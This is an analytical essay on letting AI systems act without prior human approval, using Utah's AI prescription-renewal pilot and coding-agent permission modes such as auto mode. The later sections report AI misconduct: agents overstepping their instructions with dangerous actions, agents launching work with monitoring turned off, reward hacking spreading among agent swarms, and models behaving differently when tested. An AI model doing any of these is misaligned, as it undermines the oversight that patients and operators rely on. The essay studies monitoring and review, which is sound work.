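In phase one, doctors review every decision for the first 250 patients before a renewal goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals by itself and doctors review every decision afterwards. In phase three, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, so at least 90% take effect without a doctor reading them. The company also analyses the cases passed to doctors every quarter and reviews the whole system once a year.

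Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported in August 2026 that Doctronic would check only 10% of phase-two cases, not all of them as the signed terms require. Those terms probably still hold, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the changes to the contract and doesn't include a smaller phase-two review.

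It does list a stricter condition for reaching phase two. Under the original rule, 250 patients who mostly took statins could have been enough to move blood thinners to phase two as well. Now each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the state's approval. If the groups are the nine classes in the drug list, the whole list will reach phase two only after doctors have reviewed 2,250 prescriptions in advance. However, the new rule counts prescriptions, so a patient who renews two drugs in the same group would seem to count twice.

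In August, seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. A doctor had to approve each renewal, as in version (c) of the potassium example. The results up to then provide some evidence about the software's recommendations but very little about delegation, because the software had not yet sent a renewal by itself.

### A prescriber in name only

A doctor's name appears on every renewal, and according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a doctor approves each one "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". In the later phases, the named doctor may never have heard of the patient.

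Under the agreement, the licensing division will not take action against a clinician working for Doctronic for unlawful or unprofessional conduct if the clinician relies on the software, takes part in a renewal only as the named prescriber, and has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider.

This waiver has a sensible reason, since few doctors would let their names be used on thousands of renewals if they could lose their licences over one they had no chance to read. It is also more honest than a supervising doctor's cosignature on an unread chart, because the state openly accepts that a doctor's name on a renewal doesn't mean anyone reviewed it.

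But the wording creates a bad incentive, because a doctor who phones a patient to ask about a side effect appears to lose the protection, while one who never opens the file keeps it. A careful doctor may not need the protection, since the call is good practice, but a nervous one could decide it is safer not to get involved. The doctor who signs after a nurse has used a standing order must be able to refuse, which a prescriber who never sees the case can't do.

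The licensing standards for the professionals responsible for these tools still exist, but under the waiver the division has promised not to enforce several of them against the named prescribers. The state publicly describes the standards as "untouched", which isn't true for those prescribers.

Patients can still sue, but in a May memo the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) pointed out that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. If the software harms someone in phase three, the company could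 lose money and its permission to operate, but probably nobody would lose a licence.

### Benchmarks without pass marks

In phase one, the agreement requires Doctronic to measure the share of eligible requests that its software approves, how often doctors agree with the software, and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy without a technical failure. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor. Phase three adds customer satisfaction and speed.

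The contract sets no minimum for any of these. State officials could let the pilot advance at 85% agreement or hold it back at 95% and comply either way. This flexibility may be useful in a first trial, but it also lets the company and the state decide what counts as success after seeing the results.

A higher approval rate could mean that the software handles routine cases well or that it misses reasons to refuse. A fall in referrals by pharmacists would be just as ambiguous. None of the benchmarks measures harm to patients, although the company must report any it learns about.

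### The first five months

Doctronic's results for the first five months, published in May 2026, were encouraging but hard to interpret. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them and asked for more information about the rest, which went to a second doctor. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The reviewing doctors considered the software overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to a doctor for clinical reasons.

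Out of 100 requests, the software would recommend renewing 72. The first doctor would accept about 66 of those recommendations and question six or seven. The second doctor would review the questioned ones and approve all but about two.

Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases. They may have been careful, but they work for a company that wants to reach phase two. The state has started an independent review. Fierce Healthcare described the sample as small but didn't report the number of cases, so readers can't calculate the margin of error.

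The 97% agreement rate also comes from a method that favors a high result. A second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. If two doctors each approved 91% of cases at random, this method would give a rate of about 99%. A fairer test would also send a second doctor some of the renewals that the first had accepted.

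Both doctors also judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask an important question, or the patient answered wrongly, the software and both doctors could agree and still be wrong. The results do not show how many bad recommendations the doctors would have caught, which was the most useful figure from the ventilator program at LDS Hospital.

Adam Oskowitz, a doctor and one of Doctronic's two chief executives, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to cases where it was overly cautious. Some tuning is reasonable, since an unnecessary referral delays a patient's medication and takes up a doctor's time. But a system that refers fewer safe cases may also refer fewer dangerous ones, and reviews of the cautious version can't show how many more it would miss. The agreement doesn't require Doctronic to repeat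 phase one after such a change, whereas a hospital would need new approval to change a threshold in a standing order.

The state says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer cases to doctors. Doctronic probably does gain, because the approval rate is one of its benchmarks and every referral uses the time of a doctor who works for the company.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that after about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which doctors disagreed with the software and rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Because doctors reviewed every renewal before it was sent, even mediocre software would probably have caused no serious incidents.

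Outside security testers had also tried to manipulate the system and found potential vulnerabilities. The state held that the safeguards greatly limit the danger to "typical users" and that firm limits prevent the system from supplying controlled substances. The second point is stronger, because someone who sets out to deceive the software isn't a typical user. The fixed drug list limits what such a person could get, but it still includes drugs that are dangerous if misused.

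### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that the board had learned of the pilot only after patients could use it. They also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and assess whether the drug still works. Without these checks, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

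The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that doctors were reviewing every renewal in phase one, so the pilot already met the usual standard of care. They said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and suggested safeguards, many of which the state adopted. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and that it should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting.

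This reply is convincing about phase one but offers little reassurance about phase three, where the board's objection matters most. If a renewal needs a doctor's judgment, reviewing a sample later doesn't provide that judgment for patients outside the sample. The state promised to require consistent safety before moving on, but didn't give a number that would demonstrate it.

The board described how doctors ought to renew prescriptions, which may not be how they usually do it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argued in its May memo that many ordinary renewals pass through a queue, where a covering clinician approves them with little individual review, though it acknowledged that there are few precise figures on how closely doctors review renewals. Utah pharmacists may also give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorization, for 30 days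 or the quantity last supplied. If doctors mostly click through the queue, Doctronic's questions to patients could be an improvement, since they at least cover side effects.

The two sides have since set up a joint working group, and the state now presents new proposals to board members before approving them. For later pilots, this resolves the complaint about consultation.

### Missing records and missed medication

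The May memo also discussed whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's health record. Surescripts can show that a patient collected a drug, but it doesn't reliably include laboratory results, new diagnoses or a specialist's note that the patient should stop taking it. The office acknowledged that this information matters most for long-term conditions, which are the ones the pilot covers.

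The office compared three options. Doctronic could require patients either to share their records or to have a free video appointment, it could recommend these steps and record why a patient declined, or it could carry on as before. The office chose the recommendation, partly because a requirement might exclude people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22.1% of adults in Utah. This reason seems weak, because those people could still have qualified by taking the free appointment.

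The other main reason was that the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But according to the memo itself, kidney results matter for patients taking metformin, a diabetes drug on the list. The memo also proposes that patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list, have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

For the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the office proposed asking patients about bleeding before every refill and referring any positive answer to a doctor. Patients would get a 30-day supply at first, see a doctor after about 90 days, and need current laboratory results on file. These conditions are much better than a general instruction to follow guidelines, because an inspector could check whether the company had met them. The office also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular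 heartbeat. Its list of contract changes confirms that flecainide has been removed, along with a headache remedy that contains the sedative butalbital, but doesn't mention the conditions for blood thinners.

Doctronic argues that some risk is acceptable because people are harmed when they go without their medicine. Matt Pavelle, the other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that missed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States and costs $100 billion. He attributed about 30% of the problem to "friction", such as running out of refills or being unable to afford a drug.

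Thirty percent of those deaths would be 37,500 a year, but faster renewals could prevent only some of them, since they don't make a drug cheaper or help someone who forgets to take it. The 125,000 figure is also a national estimate of deaths associated with missed medication, not a count of people who died waiting for a renewal. The argument is still sound in principle, because a patient who runs out of blood thinners while waiting weeks for a doctor's appointment could have a stroke, and nobody would record it as a failure of human review.

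The pilot hasn't yet shown that it prevents such cases. At three months the state had no robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases. The state had heard that people liked being able to use the service at night and in several languages. Pavelle says many patients come back for second and third prescriptions, which suggests they find the service convenient, but he gave no figures on whether they take their medicine more regularly.

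### From renewals to new prescriptions

Soon after authorizing Doctronic, the Utah Department of Commerce authorized Legion Health to renew psychiatric drugs other than benzodiazepines and antipsychotics. Legion's software must pass a patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. In October 2026 the state added three more pilots. In two of them, August AI will renew routine prescriptions and Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy. Neither of these two had started by October 8.

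The third, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its software may diagnose acne and issue a patient's first prescription for it. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the software uses facial photographs and structured clinical data, and can choose only from preapproved treatments. It may prescribe creams and gels such as tretinoin, but no pills. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

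Nolla's software has more authority over each case than Doctronic's, but its mistakes would usually do less damage. A patient can stop using an unsuitable acne cream, and the worst result is more likely to be irritated skin than internal bleeding. The narrow list also makes it easier for a reviewing doctor to judge whether the software was right. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases.

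Published accounts of Nolla's phases differ. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, a doctor reviews each prescription for the first 100 patients before the software issues it. For the next 500, a doctor reviews prescriptions daily after they are issued, and then reviews a sample weekly. According to the state's description of its pilots for new treatments, the first stage requires two independent doctors, the second requires weekly reviews, and the third requires a monthly sample of at least 10%.

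The state also sets a passing standard for those pilots, which Doctronic's agreement lacks. Before the software can act without prior approval, doctors must agree with it at least 95% of the time, and it must not have missed any case it should have refused. Doctronic's early results would fall short of the 95% threshold if only the first doctor's agreement counted (91%), but would meet it if agreement from either of two doctors were enough (97%). A numerical threshold therefore needs a definition of agreement, including who judges and whether a second doctor's agreement counts when the first disagrees.

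Under another rule for the new pilots, a severe adverse event or critical system failure pauses the software's independent prescribing and brings back review of every case. The company must report such an event within 24 hours. This safeguard is valuable because review returns without anyone having to persuade others that the problem is serious enough, but it depends on somebody noticing the event and connecting it to the software.

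Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says any continuation needs a new decision, and its account of the pilot doesn't report one. An end date forces the state to review the evidence again, much as the expiry of a British Patient Group Direction does. Either the office or the company may also cancel the agreement at any time.

Federal law is a larger uncertainty. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot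 began, and whether federal law lets anyone other than a licensed human prescribe these drugs.

Neither company can easily rely on the FDA's exemption for software that supports a clinician's judgment. Once the software sends a prescription straight to a pharmacy, no clinician is using its output as advice. The FDA's restraint also gives the companies little lasting protection, because the agency could change its position even if the law stays the same.

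For now, governments seem more interested in trying such systems than in stopping them. Pavelle says Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, and that Texas and Wyoming have programs similar to Utah's. The federal health department's research agency has started a program called Advocate to build AI agents that manage heart disease, whose treatments are far riskier than acne cream.

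## How AI agents gain permission to act without approval

Utah officials signed a contract before any software could send a prescription renewal by itself, but a programmer can give an AI agent similar freedom with a keyboard shortcut. Programmers were the first to use AI agents on a large scale. Coding agents write and change software by editing files and running commands. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounts for nearly half of agents' actions through the company's public interface.

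### From asking each time to checking afterwards

Suppose a programmer at a hospital asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a fault in the appointment system. Under the original default, the agent asks for approval before it changes any file or runs any command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls this default "purposefully conservative". Each proposal is advisory because the agent can't act on it until she approves it.

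She soon tires of approving the same test program, so she adds a rule that lets the agent run anything written in the programming language Python. A Python program can delete files or send data to a stranger, so this seemingly narrow rule lets the agent do almost anything on her computer. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some commands in advance, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code for Pro, Max* (2026). The article adds that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules like the Python one. It's unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules, so either nearly half of users or about a quarter had given the agent almost unlimited permission, some of them probably without realizing it.

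She could also turn off the approval questions for a whole session, and a quarter of interactive sessions started that way. Another option was "auto mode", in which a second AI system reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run. Reading files and editing them within the project need no review. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking her for approval. An organization can also let its agents work and have people read a sample of the records afterwards.

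| Arrangement | Who can introduce it | What the organization has on record |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | The vendor, an administrator or the user | A click for each action, whether or not anyone read the prompt |
| Listed actions run without asking | The vendor for harmless actions such as reading files, the user for others | A rule in a settings file, which needs no reason and no second approver |
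| Everything runs without asking for a session | The user | At most, that the user chose this mode |
| Another AI system reviews actions | The user, an administrator, or the vendor by changing the default | A decision if an administrator made it, otherwise only a setting |
| People read a sample afterwards | The organization that runs the agents | A policy, if it wrote one |

A settings file can show that the agent was free to run Python, but it doesn't have to state which systems the rule covers, who considered the risk or when the permission ends. A potassium protocol at the same hospital needs approval from three groups, but the programmer can approve her own rule alone. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between authority, which is the set of decisions an agent is permitted to make, and autonomy, which is how independently it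 makes them in practice. The programmer's rule increases the agent's autonomy, though the hospital may never have considered the agent's authority.

An administrator can properly grant AI agents permission to act without approval. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Other companies refuse some kinds of permission. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai says his company's security and legal staff considered it too dangerous to let agents skip permission checks altogether. He had started building his own reviewing tool before auto mode came out.

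The vendor can also change the arrangement for many customers at once. Anthropic released auto mode as an optional preview on March 24, 2026, and made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans starting August 14. Users who had pinned another default kept it, and the largest customers got time to review the change. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has also made AI review the default for new users.

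Anthropic announced its change and gave reasons. But a small clinic on a team plan, whose administrator had never opened the settings, would have moved from human approval to AI review without deciding to. The clinic's staff would have seen a notice on their screens, but no one responsible for its systems would have approved the change.

### What people catch when the agent asks

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the later article on the new default. As with doctors' responses to software recommendations, the acceptance rate alone can't show whether anyone reads the prompts. Anthropic notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, and infers that they look at plans more carefully. That may be true, but a plan for a new feature also gives them more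 to disagree with than a command to list files.

An experiment gives better evidence, because it measured how often people accepted a proposal that was clearly wrong. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6% of the time). Auto mode's reviewer blocked the same commands 937 times (89% of the time).

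The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The AI reviewer missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so human approval as a second layer behind the AI reviewer would have added little in this test.

The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. A programmer who might delete her own hospital's appointments would probably check more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product that did better in the comparison. Still, ordinary users would have to be several times more careful than the testers to close the gap.

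In an earlier test, the AI reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, so it didn't win by refusing everything. It did worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had attempted something dangerous that went beyond its instructions, missing 17% of them, or about nine. The true miss rate may be higher, because the test included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, which left out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

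In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's instructions as consent to it. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite part of the project's history. Another person could make the same mistake, but the programmer who gave the instruction knows what she meant. According to the article, auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every prompt, and it should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

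Evidence from real use is harder to interpret because users chose their own mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. If users followed the company's advice to approve high-stakes changes by hand, the manual sessions included more work in which a mistake could do serious harm.

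### Interrupting instead of approving

Anthropic's usage study compared new and experienced users of Claude Code before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to more than 40%. On its own, the increase looks like reviewers losing interest.

But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. New users, with around ten sessions, interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise as they gain experience. A new user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing one, so she rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets it work and steps in when it goes wrong.

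This is plausible because approving individual commands catches different mistakes from watching the agent work. If the agent misunderstands the task, each command may look harmless, and the programmer can see the problem only by following the work as a whole. Someone who clicks through 60 prompts may notice less than someone who follows the work and stops the agent after ten minutes.

The figures also allow less encouraging readings. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". These users still left 91 of every 100 turns uninterrupted. Some of the rise in interruptions may come from harder tasks, which need more human input, and people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. The study reports automatic approval and interruptions as separate averages, so it can't show whether users watched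 the sessions they ran on automatic approval.

Many interruptions had little to do with safety. Users most often stepped in to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%). In 17% of cases they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they had already received enough help. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff could have been supervising the agent just as well and finding less to correct, so interruption counts can be as ambiguous as approval counts.

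Kai uses both kinds of supervision. He does all his coding in auto mode, usually with three or four sessions running at once, and checks in when he needs to. Nobody can watch four agents closely, so this supervision is lighter than the word "monitoring" suggests. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's proposed change for him, he approves each comment before it goes out.

An interruption also has to come in time. A programmer can undo an hour of bad edits because the project keeps earlier versions, but an agent can delete a database before she has read the command. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. For those actions, approval beforehand is still better than interruption, provided that the programmer hasn't already clicked through dozens of trivial prompts.

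The study concludes that laws should focus on whether people can effectively monitor agents and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. This conclusion suits a company that sells agents, but the experiment with the testers also supports it. The argument is weaker outside programming. The study notes that people can run software to see whether it works, while checking an agent's output in medicine or law may take as much expertise as producing it.

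### How review changed inside organizations

Most programmers on a team submit each change as a pull request, a proposal that a colleague can review before the change enters the shared software. This review could make up for carelessly approving an agent's permission requests, if the colleague has time to do it.

AI increases the number of code changes, so more faults get through even if the quality of each change stays the same. Anthropic reports that, among team and enterprise customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, though they may have been more productive to begin with. Suppose a firm orders a team to double its output with AI. If the team goes from 1,000 changes to 2,000 and still has to reverse 2% of them, it will reverse 40 instead of 20. Somebody also has to notice a fault before the change is reversed, so the rate could stay level while less noticeable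 faults build up.

An order to double output can also change how closely work is reviewed, even if the order doesn't refer to review. Unless reviewers get more time, they can give each change only half as much attention. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, cite a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000. At two seconds a line, a colleague would need about 11 hours to read 20,000 lines, and more time to assess them.

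#### Companies that build AI

The companies that make AI agents have gone furthest in delegating work to them. Pistillo and colleagues at the safety research organization Apollo Research collected these companies' own figures. Anthropic's research institute reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. It uses a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, on which "leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the result. The share was 1% in March, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* (2026), and none of the work measured in August was fully autonomous. The 26% therefore describes how much work agents do between approvals and doesn't mean that the work takes effect without review.

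The figure of 50 records read by staff each week comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to the institute's report, monitors flag roughly 100,000 records a week, or one or two of every thousand that agents produce. From this, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that agents produce 50 to 100 million records a week, of which people read at most about one in a million. A March 2026 report by OpenAI implies a higher share for its coding agents, between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000.

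These fractions count only dedicated safety review. The engineer who asked for the work may also have read it closely, and reading 50 of the most suspicious records is far more useful than reading 50 chosen at random. But staff who read only flagged records can't discover what the monitors miss. Anthropic's figures also cover only its most-used internal platform, and the company acknowledges that it hasn't extensively tested how well the human readers, or the AI summaries they rely on, detect problems.

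Another AI check screens each action first. Reuters reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main platform at any one time in August, and that the check blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. That is at least 21,000 blocked actions, or nearly 700 a day. No team could have approved a billion actions by hand, so without AI review, Anthropic would realistically have had to run far fewer agents.

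Companies have a strong reason to remove approval steps. According to an Anthropic report quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. Removing an approval step saves much of that time, and companies can see the saving immediately, unlike the mistakes the step might have caught.

An agent can also keep acting while a person reviews what it has already done. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the run two and a half hours after the review began.

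Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states publicly that the company is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". This statement is much less specific than a standing order, which has to set out what staff may do and when. Senior people at these companies still decide whether to release a model. Anthropic has said it may require human approval of "certain decisions" as agents take on more, but according to Pistillo and colleagues it hasn't said which.

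#### A healthcare practice that kept the last decision

Ferris and Bonilla describe an organization that drew this line clearly. A woman with no training in software engineering used coding agents to build a healthcare practice's platform for scheduling, payroll and help with clinical notes. She couldn't have checked the code line by line. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

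She approved or revised the agent's proposed approach before it wrote anything. A separate agent then reviewed the code without seeing the conversation that produced it, and automated tests ran. She tried the result on a private copy of the platform, and nothing reached the live version without her explicit approval. The agents had no access to the practice's real data. They could suggest lessons to remember for later sessions, but she decided which ones to keep, so an agent couldn't rewrite its own instructions.

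She had therefore delegated much of the technical review but still controlled what took effect. Her approval was well informed on things she could see, such as whether the scheduling page worked, but much less so on things she knew about only through reports from other software, such as whether a backup was usable.

Some of those reports were misleading. Several backup monitors confirmed that steps in the process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without producing an error. Another report's pass rate included only the checks that returned a result. If ten of 100 checks never ran and 88 of the other 90 passed, it would show a pass rate of 98%, although only 88% of all the checks had passed.

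The worst incident came from a monitoring tool that could also make repairs. It misclassified a long-running but legitimate task as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations. The operator had kept control over new code, but the tool could change the running system without her approval.

She learned to test the tests by recreating a fault and checking that the right alarm went off. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told Ferris and Bonilla. They compared her checks with four outside security references and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items. This is a respectable result for someone without training, but it doesn't show that the platform was secure. The evidence is also a single case with no comparison group, and the operator was describing a process she had helped create.

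### Whether AI reviewers check independently

Almost all of these organizations rely on one AI system to check another. If two reviewers each have a 10% chance of missing an agent's mistake, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss it 1% of the time. If they tend to miss the same mistakes, both could miss it as much as 10% of the time, in which case the second reviewer adds cost without catching any more mistakes.

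*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that agents working together stay independent. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents to study whether agents copy teammates who cheat on a task. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

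A reviewer also needs to know where an instruction came from. When one agent delegates part of its work to another, the second agent receives the instruction where a user's request would normally appear, so everything in it looks authorized. Anthropic explains that auto mode therefore checks the task before handing it over, when the reviewer can still compare it with the user's request. Agents can also escape review entirely. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched work with monitoring turned off.

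Designers can limit what a reviewer sees. Auto mode's reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve a command. As a result, the reviewer sometimes lacks the facts to judge a command. Cursor instead lets its reviewer open the project's files, because whether a command to run a program is safe can depend on what the program contains. Gomes and McPeak report that this reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, but not how many dangerous ones it misses.

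Keeping agents apart prevents them from copying each other, but it can't remove weaknesses they acquired in training. In the healthcare practice, the agents that wrote the code and those that routinely reviewed it all came from Anthropic's Claude family, and Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that these agents might share blind spots. For difficult decisions, the operator put the same question to models from several companies, without showing any model the others' answers. This seems a better source of second opinions, although models from different companies can still make the same mistake.

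An AI reviewer can be useful without being fully independent. The Decoder reports that Anthropic examined past incidents on its own website, claude.ai, and found that automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them. Those bugs had passed whatever checks were in place at the time, so catching a third would have been a real gain, though the rest would still have gone through.

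## Which clinical checks suit AI agents

Hospitals worked out how to let nurses act without asking a doctor long before anyone had to do the same for AI agents. They designed their checks for staff who, for example, treat one patient at a time and could lose their licence. Some of these assumptions don't hold for an agent that renews prescriptions or orders potassium, but in other ways software is easier to control than people.

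### Approval and narrow conditions

A committee of doctors, nurses and pharmacists can sensibly approve a standing order because they can read all of it. Nobody can read the rule that a language model follows, so the committee has to approve instead the actions the agent may take, the test results that justify them, and the person who can switch the agent off. The approval should also name the software version.

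According to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), most academic medical centers designed their AI governance for advisory systems. Their committees ask how to validate a model's output and how to present it to clinicians. For an agent, they would also have to decide how many orders it can place before anyone reviews one.

Someone must also notice when a product needs this approval. A licensing bill in the Iowa Legislature defines "advisory AI" partly by whether the user "is expected to review" each suggestion. Under that definition, software could still count as advisory after every doctor had stopped reading its output, because they would still be expected to read it. CMS's test for standing orders is a better model because it depends on what staff can start without a practitioner's order. A hospital could extend that test to any software whose output takes effect without a person judging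 the case, even if someone clicks to accept it first.

Narrow conditions suit agents better than they suit nurses. A nurse can misread a threshold or stretch it out of sympathy for a patient. With an agent, a separate program can check every order and reject any that breaks the rule. For Houston Methodist's outpatient protocol, the program would reject an order if potassium was 3.5 or higher, creatinine was 1.5 or higher, or the dose exceeded 40 milliequivalents. It would also have to reject orders based on missing or old results, and count earlier doses toward the limit so the agent couldn't order 40 milliequivalents twice. Writing the limits into the agent's instructions is a much weaker safeguard, because the agent may misinterpret them.

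Agents can also pass work to other agents, whereas a nursing aide may not pass on a delegated task. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes an authorization system that tracks each chain of delegation and limits the scope and duration of each permission. A renewal agent could then let another agent read a patient's laboratory results without letting it prescribe.

A standing order relies on the nurse to notice exceptions that its written conditions don't cover, such as a drug the patient started yesterday. An agent may notice them too, but a hospital can't count on it. The conditions for an agent should therefore be narrower at first, for example by excluding anyone whose medication has changed since the last blood test.

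### What a clean trial proves

An employer can trust a new nurse partly because she passed her exams and worked under supervision. The exams covered only a fraction of the cases she will meet, but someone who does well on them usually handles related cases sensibly. It is riskier to assume this of software. The agent in *PhysicianBench* found all the right records and then changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one.

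A hospital can make up for this by testing software on more cases than any nurse sees in training, though the number has to be large. Suppose doctors review an agent's first 250 renewals, as in the first phase of the Doctronic pilot, and find none harmful. If the true rate of harmful renewals is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%, so 1.2% is the upper 95% confidence bound. At that rate, an agent that handles 2,000 renewals a month would make 24 harmful ones each month. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 reviewed renewals with none harmful.

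The calculation assumes that doctors recognize every harmful renewal they see. If they recognize only half, the bound doubles to about 2.4%.

Software also tends to repeat a mistake whenever the same circumstances recur, while 20 nurses make different mistakes. If an agent mishandles a combination of drugs that one patient in 500 takes, there is a 61% chance that the mistake won't occur in the first 250 patients. At 2,000 renewals a month, the agent would make that mistake about 48 times a year. A faulty standing order also leads to repeated mistakes, but a nurse sees each patient and may object.

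Repetition does make the damage easier to repair. Once somebody finds the mistake, the hospital can search the agent's log for every other patient who takes the same combination, then correct the software for all of them. With nurses, the hospital would have to rely on what they remember, and retraining them takes weeks.

Testers can run the agent on thousands of old cases and invented patients, so they don't have to wait for rare combinations to turn up by chance. But invented patients may describe their symptoms more clearly than real ones do. Pistillo and colleagues also report that AI models increasingly recognize tests and behave differently in them, and that standard tests recently failed to tell ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to pursue unintended goals. Those tests examined the models' aims, not their skill at choosing a dose, so the problem may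 be smaller for a potassium agent. A hospital can reduce it further by running the agent on real cases for a few weeks without carrying out its decisions or showing them to the doctors, who decide for themselves.

### Signatures after the fact

Signing orders promptly can alert a doctor in time to change the treatment only if the orders are few and arrive slowly. An agent that handles 2,000 prescription renewals a month around the clock sends about 39 between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m. If it develops a fault at 6 p.m., the doctor will have all 39 to review when she opens her list at 8 a.m. She might cancel some before the patients collect their drugs, but she is unlikely to reconsider all of them before her morning clinic, and requiring her to sign within an hour would only make her hurry.

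For an agent, it makes more sense to control when an action happens than when someone signs for it. The software can hold any irreversible action, such as giving potassium intravenously, until a person approves it. Other actions can often wait. If a patient has ten days of pills left, the software could wait a day before sending the renewal, so that a doctor has time to cancel it.

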